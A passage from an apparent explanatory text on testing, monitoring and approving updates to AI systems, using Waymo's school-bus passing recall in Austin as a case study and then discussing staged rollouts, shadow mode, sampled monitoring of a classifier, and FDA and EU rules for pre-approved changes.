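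On 30 October a Waymo committee approved an urgent fix that prioritized staying still for a school bus over getting out of its way. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's recall report lists no collisions and 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, rather than wait to see whether the fix worked. The letter, quoted in Quartz's *waymo has a school bus problem*, put the average at 1.5 violations per week. Five violations came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may still have had the old software, because the installation took until 17 November.

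Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it would suspend service as requested. Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause during school hours would have limited the risk while Waymo found out whether it was right.

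Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by the date of its letter, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the total at 24 by mid-January. That is five more in roughly five school weeks, allowing for holidays. The old rate of 1.5 per week would have produced seven or eight on average, with about a 24% chance of five or fewer, so the count doesn't show whether the fix reduced the rate.

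Some violations may have had other causes. CBS News reported that Waymo had received 20 citations in Austin by 1 December, whereas Waymo linked only 12 to the behaviour in its recall report. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, describes a later case that clearly happened differently. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

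A test of the car's software alone might have counted this as a pass, since the car stopped and asked for help. The regression suite also has to cover the remote workers, for example by showing them recorded scenes with known answers. The NTSB is investigating this and similar incidents in Austin and has not yet determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix, so it wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it has made "significant improvements" around school buses and has "received no citations since March", as quoted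 in the news blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

Both statements leave out figures that a tester would need. NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, and the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks from mid-September to 17 November and 30 in the following 35 school weeks. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.9. Incidents can also occur without leading to a citation, as the first known case did in September 2025. To judge the fix, an investigator would need to know how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and how many times they passed one illegally, before and after each update.

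### Monitoring in use

Monitoring lets a developer find regressions that its tests missed, if the monitoring collects the right data. For Waymo, the useful measure was how often its cars passed school buses that had their stop arms out. A car that didn't detect a bus might not have recorded passing it. Outside evidence, such as footage from the cameras on Austin's school buses, is valuable because it doesn't depend on the software being tested.

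Installing an update in stages gives developers time to detect failures before every car has the new software. Suppose a developer first updates 150 cars, and each meets one stopped school bus per school day. If the new software fails in one encounter out of 100, the developer can expect 1.5 failures a day and has a 95% chance of seeing at least one within two days. The same trial during the summer holidays would not detect this problem, because the cars would not meet stopped school buses.

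Before customers rely on a new version, the developer can run it in shadow mode, which means running it in the background while the old version stays in control. This works well for an image classifier, because the two versions' answers to each image can be compared directly. It works less well for driving, because if the new version would have braked and the old one didn't, the recording doesn't show how the traffic behind would have reacted.

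The company's classifier produces no citations, so the readers have to keep labelling a random sample. Labelling 200 images a month takes 20 hours and should turn up about six failures if the rate is still 3%. If the company investigates whenever the readers find 11 or more, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of months. It will detect a doubling of the failure rate about two thirds of the time in the first month and nearly 90% of the time within two months. Signals that take less work to collect, such as a rise in average uncertainty or in customer complaints, can prompt an extra sample between the monthly ones.

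### Approving changes in advance

If regulators that approve products before sale required a new application every time a manufacturer retrained a network, the manufacturer might leave known failures in place for months. In December 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve planned changes together with the original medical device. Manufacturers describe these changes in a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

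The plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, such as adding support for another scanner. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain the network, test the result and install the update, including the criteria the new version must meet. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The manufacturer can release a new version under the plan, without a new application, only if the version meets the criteria. Changes outside the plan are subject to the FDA's normal rules.

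The retinal scanning system that failed on a second type of machine would have been a good candidate for such a plan. The plan could have let the developers retrain the first network on scans from a new machine, provided that at most 6% of recommendations were wrong on that machine and results on the old one didn't get noticeably worse. The retrained system's 3.4% error rate would have met that limit. But the test was small and the 95% upper confidence limit was almost 8%, so if the plan required statistical confidence, the developers would have had to test more patients before releasing the update.

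The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn in use. If the developer planned a change and documented it at the first assessment, the change does not require another assessment.

Advance approval makes it harder for a manufacturer to lower its standards after seeing a disappointing result, and it lets patients benefit from repairs sooner. But the criteria cover only the problems somebody expected when writing the plan. American road law doesn't require such approval for Waymo's updates. Even with an approved plan, the August release could have passed every test if none of them included a car waiting beside a stopped school bus.
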